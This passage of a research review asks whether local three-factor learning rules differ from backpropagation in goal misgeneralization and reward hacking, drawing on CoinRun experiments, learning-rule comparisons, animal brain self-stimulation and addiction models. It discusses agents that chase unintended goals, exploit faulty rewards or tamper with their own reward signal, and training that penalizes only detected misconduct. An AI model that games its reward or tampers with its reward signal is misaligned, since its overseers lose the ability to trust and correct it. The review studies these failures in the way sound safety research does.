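Ba and colleagues dispute that large drift by itself causes forgetting. They reset the smallest weight changes to zero and found that performance on the trained task held up until they removed a very large share of them. They attribute Abdi and colleagues' earlier result to overfitting, because that study trained on only 200 examples. Hoy and colleagues also used 200 examples per task. When they trained a model on four tasks in turn, 300 ES updates per task clearly damaged performance on the earlier tasks, while 100 updates did not.

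The result also depends on how success is measured. In the data from Ba and colleagues, GRPO did better than ES on the five untrained tasks in all three models when each model had only one attempt. ES still did little harm, with a largest average loss of about half a percentage point. Forgetting under ES is therefore not inevitable, and seems to depend on the training set, the number of updates and the task.

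Hoy and colleagues also found exceptions to the low KL divergence that Qiu and colleagues reported. Training on Countdown alone produced a divergence on that task of 0.21 under ES and 0.38 under GRPO, in line with the conciseness experiment. But further training on maths shifted the answers to chemistry questions by 0.62 under ES and only 0.01 under GRPO. ES did better on instruction-following, ending 2.2 points above the original model, while GRPO ended 1.3 points below it.

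This kind of forgetting can lower the true reward if the designer expected the model to keep its other abilities, but like the drift in small networks, it is not reward hacking. A model could give short, sensible answers to easy questions and still have lost knowledge that the eight test prompts did not cover, so a repeat of the conciseness experiment should also test accuracy on unrelated tasks.

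## Goal misgeneralization under local and backpropagated learning

A learner can pursue the wrong goal even if its reward is correct, as the agent did in the sphere task from Shah and colleagues. The goal it learns depends on the network, its starting weights, its experiences and possibly the rule that changes its weights. If local rules favour different solutions from backpropagation, identical rewards could produce different goals. The evidence supports this only by analogy, because it comes from agents that learned by backpropagation and from local rules on tasks with correct answers instead of rewards.

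### The two conditions and CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed two conditions for goal misgeneralization. First, the training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over to new situations. Otherwise it tends to memorise sequences of actions and fails at everything when the situation changes. Second, some unintended goal must coincide with the intended one during training but differ from it later. Both conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Whether the agent learns the unintended goal depends mostly on which goal is easier to learn with the given network and training algorithm. Langosco and colleagues expect unintended goals to be easier to learn if they rely on simpler features or give more frequent feedback.

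Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives the only reward, 10. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agents learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that uses backpropagation. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

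Placing the coin at random in only 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Even without such levels, agents missed the coin slightly less often than a policy that could not see it would have, so the coin had some effect on their behavior.

The agent and its critic had learned different unintended goals. The critic predicted the highest reward next to the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its predictions. To find out what the agent was pursuing, the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right, which showed that it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall.

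The two goals don't have to match perfectly during training. In another game, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. They trained with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

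### How training leaves the choice open

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that training can produce a policy that pursues an unintended goal if that goal rarely conflicts with the intended one. The proof scales rewards so that each level gives between 0 and 1, and assumes the goals conflict in a share α of the training levels. A policy that pursues the unintended goal everywhere loses no reward in the other levels, so its average reward is at most α below the best possible. If training can stop at any policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at this one.

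With random coins in 2 percent of levels, for example, a learner that stops 0.03 short of the best reward could ignore the coin. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and in CoinRun 2 percent was enough to help a great deal. But a noisy local rule often stops further from the best reward than backpropagation does, which makes ε larger. A learner trained with such a rule might therefore need more levels with random coins before it learned to follow the coin. This is a prediction based on the theorem, which does not cover learning rules.

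The study also tested a remedy in small grid worlds. An adversary chose training levels in which the agent's reward fell furthest below the best possible, so an agent that ignored the true goal would soon meet levels where doing so lowered its reward. This made goal misgeneralization less common but did not eliminate it. The remedy changes the levels and not the weight update, so it could in principle work with a three-factor rule, but it requires a correct reward in the levels where the goals conflict.

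Agents still develop consistent preferences when training doesn't distinguish between the possible goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used PPO to train 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. For each agent, they fitted a single score to every object, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90 percent of held-out pairs.

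Shape usually influenced these choices more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite with different objects. Their agent, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. A test of learning rules should therefore use several pairs of features, because a preference found with one pair may reverse with another.

Preferences also depended on training history. Most of Brown and Young's agents trained on one object and then on a second, and they continued to value features of the first even when the second lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new one. Swapping the order of the objects could change the final preferences considerably. Every agent used the same algorithm and type of network, so the experiment cannot show whether a different update rule would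 change these preferences.

### Two cues that always agree

A single unit is enough to show where the learning rule could matter. Suppose it chooses whether to go right or left using two cues, the end wall and the coin. The wall is more conspicuous, so its input is +3 when it is on the right and −3 when it is on the left. The coin's input is +1 or −1. During training both are always on the same side, and the unit earns a reward for going there. When both are on the right, it goes right with probability

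p = sigmoid(3w_wall + w_coin)

Under backpropagation, R-max and node perturbation, each weight changes in proportion to its own input, so the wall's weight always changes three times as much as the coin's. If both weights start at zero and training continues until the sum in the brackets is 5, they end at 1.5 and 0.5. The wall then contributes 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 to the choice, nine times the coin's 0.5. In a model that Brown and Young fitted to their agents, more salient features similarly gain value faster.

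When the coin moves to the other side, the unit goes towards the wall with probability sigmoid(4.5 − 0.5), or 98 percent. But different starting weights can reverse this preference without affecting performance in training:

| Starting weights (wall, coin) | Final weights (wall, coin) | Correct in training | Chooses the wall when the cues conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1.5, 0.5 | 99.3% | 98% |
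| −0.5, 1.5 | 1.0, 2.0 | 99.3% | 73% |
| −1, 3 | 0.5, 3.5 | 99.3% | 12% |

All three units begin training at 50 percent correct. Nothing in their rewards would reveal that they are learning different goals.

Weight perturbation behaves differently because its weights drift randomly. The training reward depends only on the sum 3w_wall + w_coin. Lowering the wall's weight by 1 and raising the coin's by 3 leaves that sum unchanged, so the weights can drift freely in this direction, and this drift can change which goal is learned. Two runs with the same starting weights could end up with different goals yet perform equally well in training. Backpropagation with weight decay would instead gradually erase the difference in starting weights and bring every unit closer to the first row.

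Hebbian learning without reward would also favour the wall. Each weight grows with the product of its input and the unit's output, so the wall's weight grows three times as fast as the coin's. In a larger network, Hebbian changes in the hidden layers would tend to build features around whatever varies most in the image, and a tall wall covers more of the screen than a coin. The reward-independent part of R-STDP could have a similar effect.

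Feedback alignment gives the same updates as backpropagation for this unit, because there are no hidden layers to receive random feedback. In a deeper network, the random feedback initially influences which hidden neurons the reward strengthens, so the goal could depend on the feedback weights as well as the starting weights. These are all predictions from the equations. They concern preferences between features, which accuracy on ordinary test data does not measure.

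### Truncated gradients and sharp solutions

The most direct comparison of how local rules generalize comes from supervised learning. *Beyond accuracy* (Liu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) compares backpropagation through time (BPTT) with three local rules for training recurrent networks, in which neurons also send signals to one another across time steps. The local rules, e-prop, MDGL and RFLO, truncate the gradient by leaving out some paths. RFLO is closely related to e-prop and uses fixed random feedback weights.

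The networks were small, with 30 to 128 neurons, and learned three tasks:

- classifying handwritten digits that they read one row at a time;
- producing a fixed target signal;
- deciding whether two cues separated by a delay were the same.

The researchers tested the networks with noise added to the digits and to the input for the target signal, and with longer delays between the cues. They measured the generalization gap, which is how much worse a network performs in testing than in training. In all three tasks, the local rules had larger gaps than BPTT, and their gaps varied more between runs with different starting weights.

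The local rules also tended to reach solutions where the error had higher curvature. Runs with higher curvature generally had larger gaps, although Liu, Ghosh and colleagues describe the relationship as messy.

Step size offers an explanation. Any approximate gradient can be split into a part along the true gradient and a part at right angles to it. Let ρ be the length of the first part relative to the true gradient. It ranged from 0.02 to 0.3 in their experiments. For a single weight w at distance w from the bottom of a valley with curvature λ, one update with learning rate η gives

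w → (1 − ρηλ)w

With η = 0.1 and λ = 30, the exact gradient from BPTT has ρ = 1 and multiplies the distance to the bottom of the valley by −2. Each step overshoots and lands twice as far away, so the learner leaves the valley. With ρ = 0.1, the factor is 0.7, and the smaller steps let the learner settle at the bottom.

Liu, Ghosh and colleagues proved a version of this for recurrent networks with one output. Their upper limit on the curvature is 1/η for BPTT and 1/(ρη) for an approximate rule. (The calculation for one weight gives twice these limits, but the ratio is the same.) At equal learning rates and the measured values of ρ, the local rules could settle in valleys about 3 to 50 times as sharp as BPTT could.

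Raising the learning rate does not solve the problem, because it also enlarges the part of the update orthogonal to the gradient. When the researchers scaled up e-prop's updates to match BPTT's progress along the gradient, the numbers in the network quickly overflowed. Gradually lowering the learning rate from a high starting value helped a little, but a gap remained.

They also did the reverse and multiplied the BPTT updates by ρ. BPTT then reached solutions about as sharp as those from e-prop and generalized worse. This indicates that the sharper solutions come from small steps, not from locality itself. Ordinary BPTT truncated to only some of the time steps showed the same tendency.

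Poor training does not seem to explain the sharpness either. On the digits, e-prop reached only about 70 percent training accuracy, while BPTT with reduced steps exceeded 95 percent and had similar curvature. When the researchers stopped ordinary BPTT early, when its test accuracy matched e-prop's, its curvature was still about an eighth of e-prop's.

### The influence of the starting weights

A later study found that the choice of rule can matter less than the starting weights. Liu, Yang and Cueva (2025), in *Can Biologically Plausible Temporal Credit Assignment Rules Match BPTT for Neural Similarity?*, trained recurrent networks on tasks that monkeys had performed while researchers recorded their neurons. They rotated each network's activity to fit the recordings as closely as possible and measured the remaining distance. These are the distances for a reaching task, with all the trained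 networks at about 80 percent of full accuracy:

| Scale of the starting weights | BPTT | e-prop | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.461 | 0.461 | 0.565 |
| 0.5 | 0.423 | 0.437 | 0.529 |
| 1.0 | 0.398 | 0.407 | 0.467 |
| 1.5 | 0.428 | 0.432 | 0.508 |

Changing the scale of the starting weights changed the distance by up to 0.063, compared with at most 0.014 for changing the learning rule. The network's architecture could also have a larger effect than the rule.

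The learning rule did sometimes matter. On another set of recordings, BPTT ended at a distance of 0.395 and e-prop at 0.442. At equal accuracy, node perturbation and evolution strategies left networks further from the recordings than BPTT did. This suggests that learning from random perturbations can lead to different solutions than approximating the gradient.

The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Two networks can be equally similar to a monkey's brain and still respond differently to a noisy digit or a misplaced coin. Liu, Yang and Cueva say that their result does not make e-prop and BPTT functionally indistinguishable, and note that e-prop struggles on some tasks. Both studies suggest that an experiment on goals should start each rule from the same weights and repeat the comparison with several sets of starting weights. Liu, Yang and Cueva's proof for a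 very simple linear network also supports this, since e-prop converged to the solution found by BPTT for some starting weights and diverged from it for others.

### Incompetence or a wrong goal

The larger generalization gaps do not show that local rules would make goal misgeneralization more common, because none of the three tasks contained a second goal. In goal misgeneralization, a network competently pursues a different goal, whereas a network that misreads a noisy digit or forgets a cue during a longer delay has lost some of its ability.

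Langosco and colleagues used a small grid world to measure whether a path looked more like that of an agent seeking some goal or that of a policy with no goal. A policy that walked reliably to the goal's old location had a 99.99 percent probability of being goal-directed, compared with about 7 percent for one that had memorised its route and got lost.

Worse generalization could make goal misgeneralization appear less often, because an agent shows this failure only if it remains capable in the new environment. Suppose two agents ignore the coin, but one can finish 90 percent of new CoinRun levels and the other only 40 percent. If the experimenter counts how often each agent runs past the coin to the end, the less capable one will seem much safer, although both have the same goal. A fairer comparison would include only the levels that each agent finishes.

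Curvature doesn't identify the goal either. In the two-cue example, the training reward depends on the weights only through the sum 3w_wall + w_coin. All three trained units have the same sum, so their curvature is identical even though one strongly prefers the wall and another the coin. In a real game, moving right might even be the flatter solution because it needs less precise vision than finding a coin, and a preference for flat solutions would then encourage the wrong goal.

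Local rules may differ in the kind of solution they favour. Truncated gradients allow sharp solutions, while weight perturbation favours flat ones. The noise in R-max and node perturbation has two competing effects. It forces small steps, which allow learning to settle in sharp minima, but it may also push learning back out of them. Liu, Ghosh and colleagues point out that the direction of the noise matters. The random variation in ordinary gradient training tends to align with the sharpest directions, which helps learners escape sharp minima, whereas the errors from truncation did not.

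### Predictions for CoinRun

As of December 2026, we had found no CoinRun experiments that used a local learning rule. The table gives predictions for agents trained with the coin always at the end of the level and then tested with it elsewhere.

| Rule | Expected behaviour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| R-STDP | Mostly dies or gets stuck, possibly while trying to move right | It has mainly worked in shallow networks, and the game requires learning from images |
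| R-max, node perturbation | Runs to the end, like a backpropagation agent, if it learns to finish levels | They follow the same average gradient |
| Weight perturbation, evolution strategies | Usually runs to the end, but varies more between runs | The weights drift in directions that training does not test |
| Feedback alignment | Runs to the end, with some extra variation | Random feedback affects which features the hidden layers learn |
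| e-prop | Runs to the end, but may handle new obstacles less well | Its updates omit some paths through the network |
| Q-AGREL | Runs to the end | Its updates match backpropagation of the error in predicted reward |

Almost any of these rules should easily learn to move right, because the end of the level is always to the right of the start and the agent doesn't need to recognise the coin or the wall. A rule that trains hidden layers poorly may depend on such habits even more, because recognising a small coin takes better visual features. But it would also be worse at avoiding enemies, so many of its failures would count as incompetence rather than goal misgeneralization.

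Testing whether e-prop's truncation affects goals would require changing the original experiment to train a recurrent agent. Langosco and colleagues used feedforward networks, which have none of the recurrent paths that e-prop leaves out. The prediction for Q-AGREL is also less certain than it looks, because the original agents learned a policy directly rather than choosing actions by their predicted value. Brown and Young list value-based methods as important future work, so the comparison should include a backpropagation agent of that kind.

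The most informative measurement would be the percentage of training levels that must have a randomly placed coin before agents trained with each rule start to follow the coin. With PPO, randomizing the coin in only about 2 percent of levels produced a large improvement. If agents trained with a local rule needed 10 percent, despite starting from the same weights as the PPO agents and finishing levels equally well, that would be direct evidence that the learning rule affects which goal an agent learns.

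## Errors in the third factor itself

The calculations so far assume that the reward reaches the connections intact. In a brain, and in some artificial networks, it first passes through several stages, and an error at any stage changes what the learner learns. Such errors can spoil learning from a correct reward or make an exploit harder to unlearn. Most of the evidence comes from animals and applies to artificial learners only by analogy.

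### Source, critic and broadcast

The signal starts at a reward source, such as a game score or the taste of food. A critic subtracts the expected reward to get a prediction error, and a broadcast carries that error to the connections.

| Where the error arises | Example | Does a backpropagation learner have the same weak point? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward source | The score counts targets instead of finished races | Yes |
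| Critic | It predicts too much reward in some situations | Yes, if it has a critic |
| Broadcast | Bad surprises arrive more weakly than good ones | Only if the program distorts the number before using it |

Unlike GRPO, actor-critic learners such as the CoinRun agents have a learned critic alongside the part that chooses actions, and backpropagation can train both. A single prediction error scales the whole update, so a critic's mistake affects all of it, whether the learner uses backpropagation or a local three-factor rule. Even a perfect critic cannot correct a misspecified reward, because it learns to predict the proxy reward.

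A critic's errors can do more harm when eligibility traces are short. Suppose the intended action leads to a reward of 0.6, which the critic predicts correctly. A detour leads to only 0.2, but the critic predicts 1.0 as soon as the learner starts on it. The learner gets a signal of 1.0 at that moment and a correction of −0.8 when the reward arrives. If a fraction κ of the trace remains by then, the detour's credit is 1.0 − 0.8κ, compared with 0.6 for the intended action. With a trace time constant of one second, the detour gets more credit whenever the reward takes longer than about 0.7 seconds, until the critic learns the correct value. A backpropagation learner that relies equally heavily on the critic's immediate predictions makes the same error.

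The broadcast is where brains and computer programs differ most. A program can copy a negative number exactly, but dopamine neurons respond much less to a missing reward than to an unexpected one. Suppose negative errors arrive at a quarter of their proper strength, and the critic also learns from the broadcast. If an exploit pays 1 on half of its uses, the critic's prediction V settles where

0.5 · (1 − V) = 0.5 · V/4

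which gives V = 0.8, although the exploit pays only 0.5 on average. A learner that chooses by predicted reward would prefer it to an intended action that always pays 0.6. This lowers the proxy reward too, so it is failed learning and not reward hacking.

Distorted errors can also affect how long a behaviour lasts after rewards stop. *Value Learning and Arousal in the Extinction of Probabilistic Rewards* (2014) describes a model in which enlarging the dopamine error made the learner overestimate rewards and lose the behaviour more slowly. Shrinking the error had the opposite effects.

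### Animals that stimulate their own brains

In the early 1950s, James Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the place where he had last sent a brief current into its brain, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999). In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, Olds and Milner (1954) then let rats switch on the current themselves by pressing a lever. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the lever worked for three hours and then did nothing for 30 minutes, and the researchers compared the share of each period the rats spent pressing. Rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, pressed regularly for long periods with the current as their only reward. Rats with electrodes at some other sites avoided the current.

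In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) measured how strong the effect was. Rats pressed a pedal at least 200 times an hour when it delivered current to the brain, and up to 7,000 times at the most effective sites. Without current, they pressed about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. To get more stimulation, well-fed rats crossed a grid that shocked their feet, and they endured far more painful shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would for a meal. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate.

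The result depended on where the electrode was. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a region that regulates hunger and other basic needs, showed no sign of having had enough. One rat with an electrode further forward pressed about 1,000 times whether it had an hour or a whole day. Perhaps stimulation bypassed the brain's satiety checks at some sites but not at others, though Olds's data cannot establish this.

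Later experiments targeted the broadcast more directly. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (2013), Rossi, Sukharnikova and colleagues let mice press a lever to activate their dopamine neurons with light. The mice learned to press without any natural reward, and their pressing did not decline with satiation as it does for food. In *Dopamine Neuron-Specific Optogenetic Stimulation in Rhesus Macaques* (2016), monkeys chose between two cues that predicted the same drink. Stimulating dopamine neurons when the drink followed one of the cues increased that cue's value.

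Dopamine may not fully explain the older results. *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage in the final common path* (2020) concludes that electrical stimulation can be rewarding without acting through dopamine neurons.

Self-stimulation resembles reward tampering because the animal acts on the signal rather than on the things the signal normally tracks. The experimenters provided the lever, so the results do not show how often a learner would find such an exploit on its own. But they show that learning in a brain has no general protection against such tampering. A backpropagation agent that could write to its own reward memory would have the same incentive.

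### A prediction error that cannot be learned away

Normally a reward stops driving learning once the critic predicts it. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, proposed that cocaine and some other drugs prevent this by raising dopamine directly. If we leave out delays and later rewards, his prediction error is

δ = max(R − V + D, D)

where R is the drug's ordinary reward, V is the critic's prediction and D is the extra dopamine. After each dose, V rises by ηδ, where η is the learning rate.

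Because of the maximum, δ never falls below D, so V keeps rising. If the drug only added D, the error would be R − V + D, and V would settle at R + D, so the extra dopamine would have the same effect on the critic as a slightly larger reward. Redish used R = 1 and D = 0.025 in his simulations. If η is 0.1, V first climbs to 1 and then gains 0.0025 per dose, so it takes 400 more doses to reach 2.

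In the simulations, the drug became more attractive with experience, although a large enough alternative reward could still compete with it. Raising the cost reduced drug choices only about half as steeply as it reduced choices of a natural reward. Redish thought it highly unlikely that values really grow without limit. When he made dopamine 1 percent less effective after each dose, the values stayed finite and the other results were similar.

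The model makes two predictions about learning from cues:

- **Two dopamine responses.** After training, dopamine should rise both at a cue for the drug and at the drug itself, whereas a fully predicted natural reward produces no response. Redish cites an experiment that found both responses in rats trained with cocaine. *Disordered gambling*, a later review, describes tests in humans as more equivocal.
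- **No blocking.** Animals normally learn little about a new cue if an older cue already predicts the reward, an effect called blocking. Cocaine should always leave an error for the new cue to absorb.

Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler (2007), in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*, tested the second prediction. One group of rats heard a tone with each dose of cocaine they gave themselves, and another group had no cue. Both groups then received a tone and a light together with each dose. Later, the light alone could reinforce a new response only in the group without earlier tone training. Contrary to the model, the tone had blocked learning about the light in the rats already trained with it.

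The model also implies that drugs have a special power to cause addiction. *Disordered gambling* notes that this makes gambling addiction hard to explain. Redish moved to a broader theory in *Addiction as vulnerabilities in the decision process* (Redish, Jensen and Johnson, 2008), which describes addiction as a failure of the decision-making system, which can go wrong in several ways.

Even if the model is wrong about cocaine, it describes a fault that an artificial broadcast could have. Suppose a faulty circuit never lets the error δ after an exploit fall below D. The exploit's value then rises each time the learner uses it, even after the designer corrects the proxy reward to zero, because δ is still D. The learners in the earlier examples recovered slowly once the reward was corrected, but this one would never recover. A backpropagation program with the same lower limit on its prediction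 errors would behave the same way, so the fault is in the signal and not in local learning.

### Trained animals that return to instinct

A trainer may also control only part of an animal's reward. Keller and Marian Breland trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species for shows, displays and advertisements. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes animals that learned a task and then gradually stopped doing it properly, although the Brelands had not changed the rewards.

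They taught pigs to carry large wooden coins to a "piggy bank" and fed them after every four or five coins. At first the pigs worked quickly. Over weeks or months they began dropping the coins, pushing them along the ground with their snouts and tossing them in the air. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and no longer earned enough food in a day. Making the pig hungrier made the problem worse. A raccoon with a similar task rubbed its two coins together for minutes at a time instead of letting go of them.

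The Brelands called this instinctive drift, because the new behaviours resembled how each species handles food in nature. It is not reward hacking of the trainer's reward, because the pigs lost food. Nor does accidental credit explain it well, since rooting delayed the food. (The Brelands allowed that superstition might explain another case, in which chickens scratched the floor while waiting on a platform.)

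Handling food-like objects may itself be rewarding, in which case the third factor would have combined the trainer's food with an innate reward, and the pig might have been maximizing its full reward quite well. Alternatively, an innate tendency, or learning that does not depend on reward, may have drawn the pig away from the task. The Brelands did not measure dopamine or synapses, and they reported selected cases without control groups, so their evidence cannot distinguish these explanations.

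The explanations imply different remedies. If the coins supplied a second reward, a larger food reward might outweigh it. If the drift did not depend on reward, changing the food might do little. The first problem can also affect a backpropagation learner if its designer adds an internal bonus, such as one for exploring, that competes with the main reward.

### What dopamine carries

These interpretations depend partly on whether dopamine signals reward prediction errors. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes the basic finding as one of the most replicated in neuroscience. In the original monkey experiments, 55 to 80 percent of the recorded dopamine neurons fired more for unexpected rewards, fired less when an expected reward was missing, and did not change their firing when a reward was fully expected. In rats, activating dopamine neurons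 at the right moment removed blocking, as the theory predicts.

But dopamine neurons differ between pathways, and many do not follow this pattern. Even neurons that usually follow it can respond when one reward replaces another of similar size. Dopamine can also rise steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. This looks more like a value signal, although a modified prediction-error model can reproduce it. Dudhabhate and Costa consider a pure value signal incompatible with other findings, including evidence that dopamine supports learning when there is no reward.

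*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet et al., 2025) studied mice that had to move left or right depending on a sound. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine activity reflected how unexpected a movement was, not how good its result was. This action prediction error strengthened associations that the mice repeated. It could stabilise what the mice had learned from the reward prediction error, but they could not use it to learn which response earned a reward.

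The different readings lead to different predictions about a wrong reward:

| What the third factor carries | Likely effect of a wrong reward |
|---|---|
| Reward prediction error | The exploit gains strength until the critic predicts its reward |
| Value | The learner may linger in promising situations without finishing the task |
| Size of a surprise, good or bad | A sudden penalty could strengthen an exploit if the signal has no sign |
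| Errors about events other than reward | The learner improves its model of the world, which could help it plan new exploits |
| Action prediction error | An exploit that the reward has already taught becomes a habit |

Habits could make a correction much less effective. Suppose a learner uses an exploit with probability

p = sigmoid(w + 3(2h − 1))

where w depends on past rewards and h is the share of recent choices that used the exploit. Once the exploit is common, the habit keeps p at about 93 percent even if w falls to zero. Only when w drops below about −0.42 does the habit collapse, and then the exploit disappears quickly. A designer who corrected the reward might therefore see almost no change for a long time. A backpropagation learner with the same habit term would do the same.

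### When value counts as reward

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how much damage it can do to confuse the reward for being in a situation with its value, meaning the reward that is likely to follow. Their simplest example has three states:

- In the common state, the reward is 0. If the agent tries to leave, it succeeds with only a small probability ε at each step.
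- The instrumental state comes next, and each step there costs 1. The agent can stay or move on.
- The terminal state gives a large reward M and then returns the agent to the common state.

With M = 20 and ε = 0.01, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. If a proxy gives the instrumental state a reward of 1, staying there earns 1 per step, while completing the cycle earns 21/102, or about 0.21 per step. The best policy under the proxy is therefore to stay forever, which earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

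Marklund and colleagues describe the confusion by a mixture

proxy reward = (1 − β) · true reward + β · value

up to a change of scale and an added constant. In the example, a β of just over 6 percent is enough to make the agent stay. They prove that for any fixed β above zero, the proxy's best policy is the worst possible one when M is large enough and ε is small enough. They expect similar trouble in more complex environments if the most rewarding states are hard to revisit, and if valuable states with poor immediate rewards are easy to revisit.

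This confusion can arise when a program learns a reward from people's choices, because people often choose a situation for what it will lead to. In one study that Marklund and colleagues discuss, an agent with a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge instead of finishing the level.

Marklund and colleagues do not discuss critics, but a critic also produces a signal about future reward, so the same confusion might affect a three-factor learner. The equations suggest that it depends on what the broadcast carries. A temporal-difference error is

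δ = reward − average reward + value of next state − value of current state

The table compares this error with a broadcast of value alone, using the correct values and setting the common state's value to zero.

| Choice in the instrumental state | Prediction error | Value of next state |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | −1.19 | 18.6 |
| Move on | 0 | 19.8 |

The prediction error subtracts the value of the agent's previous state, which discourages the agent from staying where it is. A third factor of this kind does not repeatedly reward the agent for expecting the same future reward.

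A broadcast of value alone could cause the problem. If the learner credited only its latest choice, moving on would still earn more credit than staying, 19.8 compared with 18.6. But with a trace that keeps a share κ after each step, staying once before moving on earns 18.6 + 19.8κ, which is more than 19.8 when κ exceeds about 6 percent. A one-second trace keeps 37 percent if steps are a second apart, so the learner would keep putting off the move.

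Marklund and colleagues cite work on the advantage, which is how much better an action does than the best policy does on average from the same state. A correct critic's prediction error equals the advantage on average. Treating the exact advantage as a reward preserves the best policies, but agents trained on learned approximations did poorly in several test environments. So the result applies directly to a third factor that broadcasts value, but not to one that broadcasts an accurate prediction error. An inaccurate critic falls between these two cases. A backpropagation learner would have the same problem if its program used value as reward.

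### Networks that produce their own third factor

Some networks learn to generate the third factor themselves. *Meta-SpikePropamine* (Schmidgall and Hays, 2023) used two spiking networks. One chose actions and changed its connections by a three-factor rule with eligibility traces. The other took the reward as input and produced the third factors, with separate signals for strengthening and weakening connections.

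One of their tasks was a simulated T-shaped maze in which the correct turn was towards the side with more cues. The researchers shuffled which input neurons carried the cues, so the first network had to relearn what the inputs meant from a few rewarded trials. They then scored it on a test trial and used backpropagation to adjust the parameters of the plasticity rule and the modulatory network. Over many rounds, the system learned how to pick up new cue assignments from those few trials.

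This adds another place where the reward can be wrong. An error in the test score would shape the modulatory network itself, which could then produce a faulty third factor even when later rewards were correct. If only the reward input were wrong, the outer training could instead train the modulatory network to compensate. For example, if the reward input were consistently reversed, the network could learn to reverse the third factor. This correction would depend on the test score for information about the true reward. These are only predictions, because Schmidgall and Hays used a correct reward. Their system also relies on backpropagation, so it is not a purely local learner.

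Songbirds also produce part of their own teaching signal. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, a young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to whether a note came closer to the remembered song than expected. When the bird sings to a potential mate, its brain suppresses these responses. Because the teaching signal depends on memory, a bird that misremembers the song could learn the wrong one even if the rest of its learning worked perfectly.

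### Byrnes and the design of the reward function

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that choosing the reward function is the most important problem in brain-like AI. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning subsystem acquires knowledge and skills. The steering subsystem is mostly innate and supplies the rewards and other signals that determine what the learning subsystem learns.

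On this view, a small change to the reward can matter far more than the details of the learning rule. Reversing the reward for winning a board game would train the same program to lose expertly. Byrnes expects a powerful brain-like AI with the wrong reward not to care whether people live or die. Finding the right reward is hard partly because training can punish only the misconduct that someone detects, so a penalty for bad behaviour in practice penalizes getting caught.

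Byrnes also proposes that the learning subsystem contains many "Thought Assessors", which learn to predict the steering subsystem's signals. They would let innate drives respond to learned ideas that evolution could not have specified, such as a colleague's respect. These assessors resemble critics, except that the steering subsystem can use their predictions to generate further rewards, while an ordinary critic only predicts a reward that comes from elsewhere. In such a system, a learned mistake could change the reward source itself.

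The Asterisk essay presents the theory favorably and cites some support, including a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That would make sense if much of the brain's specific evolved design were in the steering subsystem. But according to the essay, the details are far from validated, and testing them may require large brain-mapping projects.

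Several objections concern how far the argument applies:

- **The brain may not be a reinforcement learner in the usual sense.** Some neuroscientists object that its rewards come from inside the brain, and that it may not maximize a discounted sum of future rewards. Byrnes uses a broader definition, under which it is enough that rewards reinforce behaviour.
- **Future AI may not resemble the brain.** Byrnes doubts that large language models will lead to true general intelligence. Many researchers disagree, and if they are right, his account of the brain may say little about AI safety.
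- **A human-like reward may not be safe in a much more capable system.** Even a complete understanding of how the brain steers itself might not show how to steer a superintelligence.

The CoinRun agents learned the wrong goal from a correct reward, so even a good reward function would need training situations that distinguish the intended goal from its alternatives. The learning rule could still affect which of those goals the agent adopts, even if Byrnes is right that the reward matters more.

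## Robots and neuromorphic hardware trained by local rules

Engineers have trained robots and brain-inspired chips with several local rules. None of the experiments below used a deliberately wrong reward, so they are evidence about reward hacking only by analogy. Most also could not have detected accidental hacking, because they scored each learner by the same reward that trained it. The chips are still relevant because they make it practical for a robot to keep learning during use, when a fault in the reward may go unnoticed.

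### Why neuromorphic chips favour local rules

An ordinary computer keeps its processor and memory apart, and moving data between them creates a bottleneck. *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control* (2026) explains that neuromorphic chips avoid this by using many artificial neurons and synapses that work in parallel. The chips compute mainly when a spike occurs, which saves energy.

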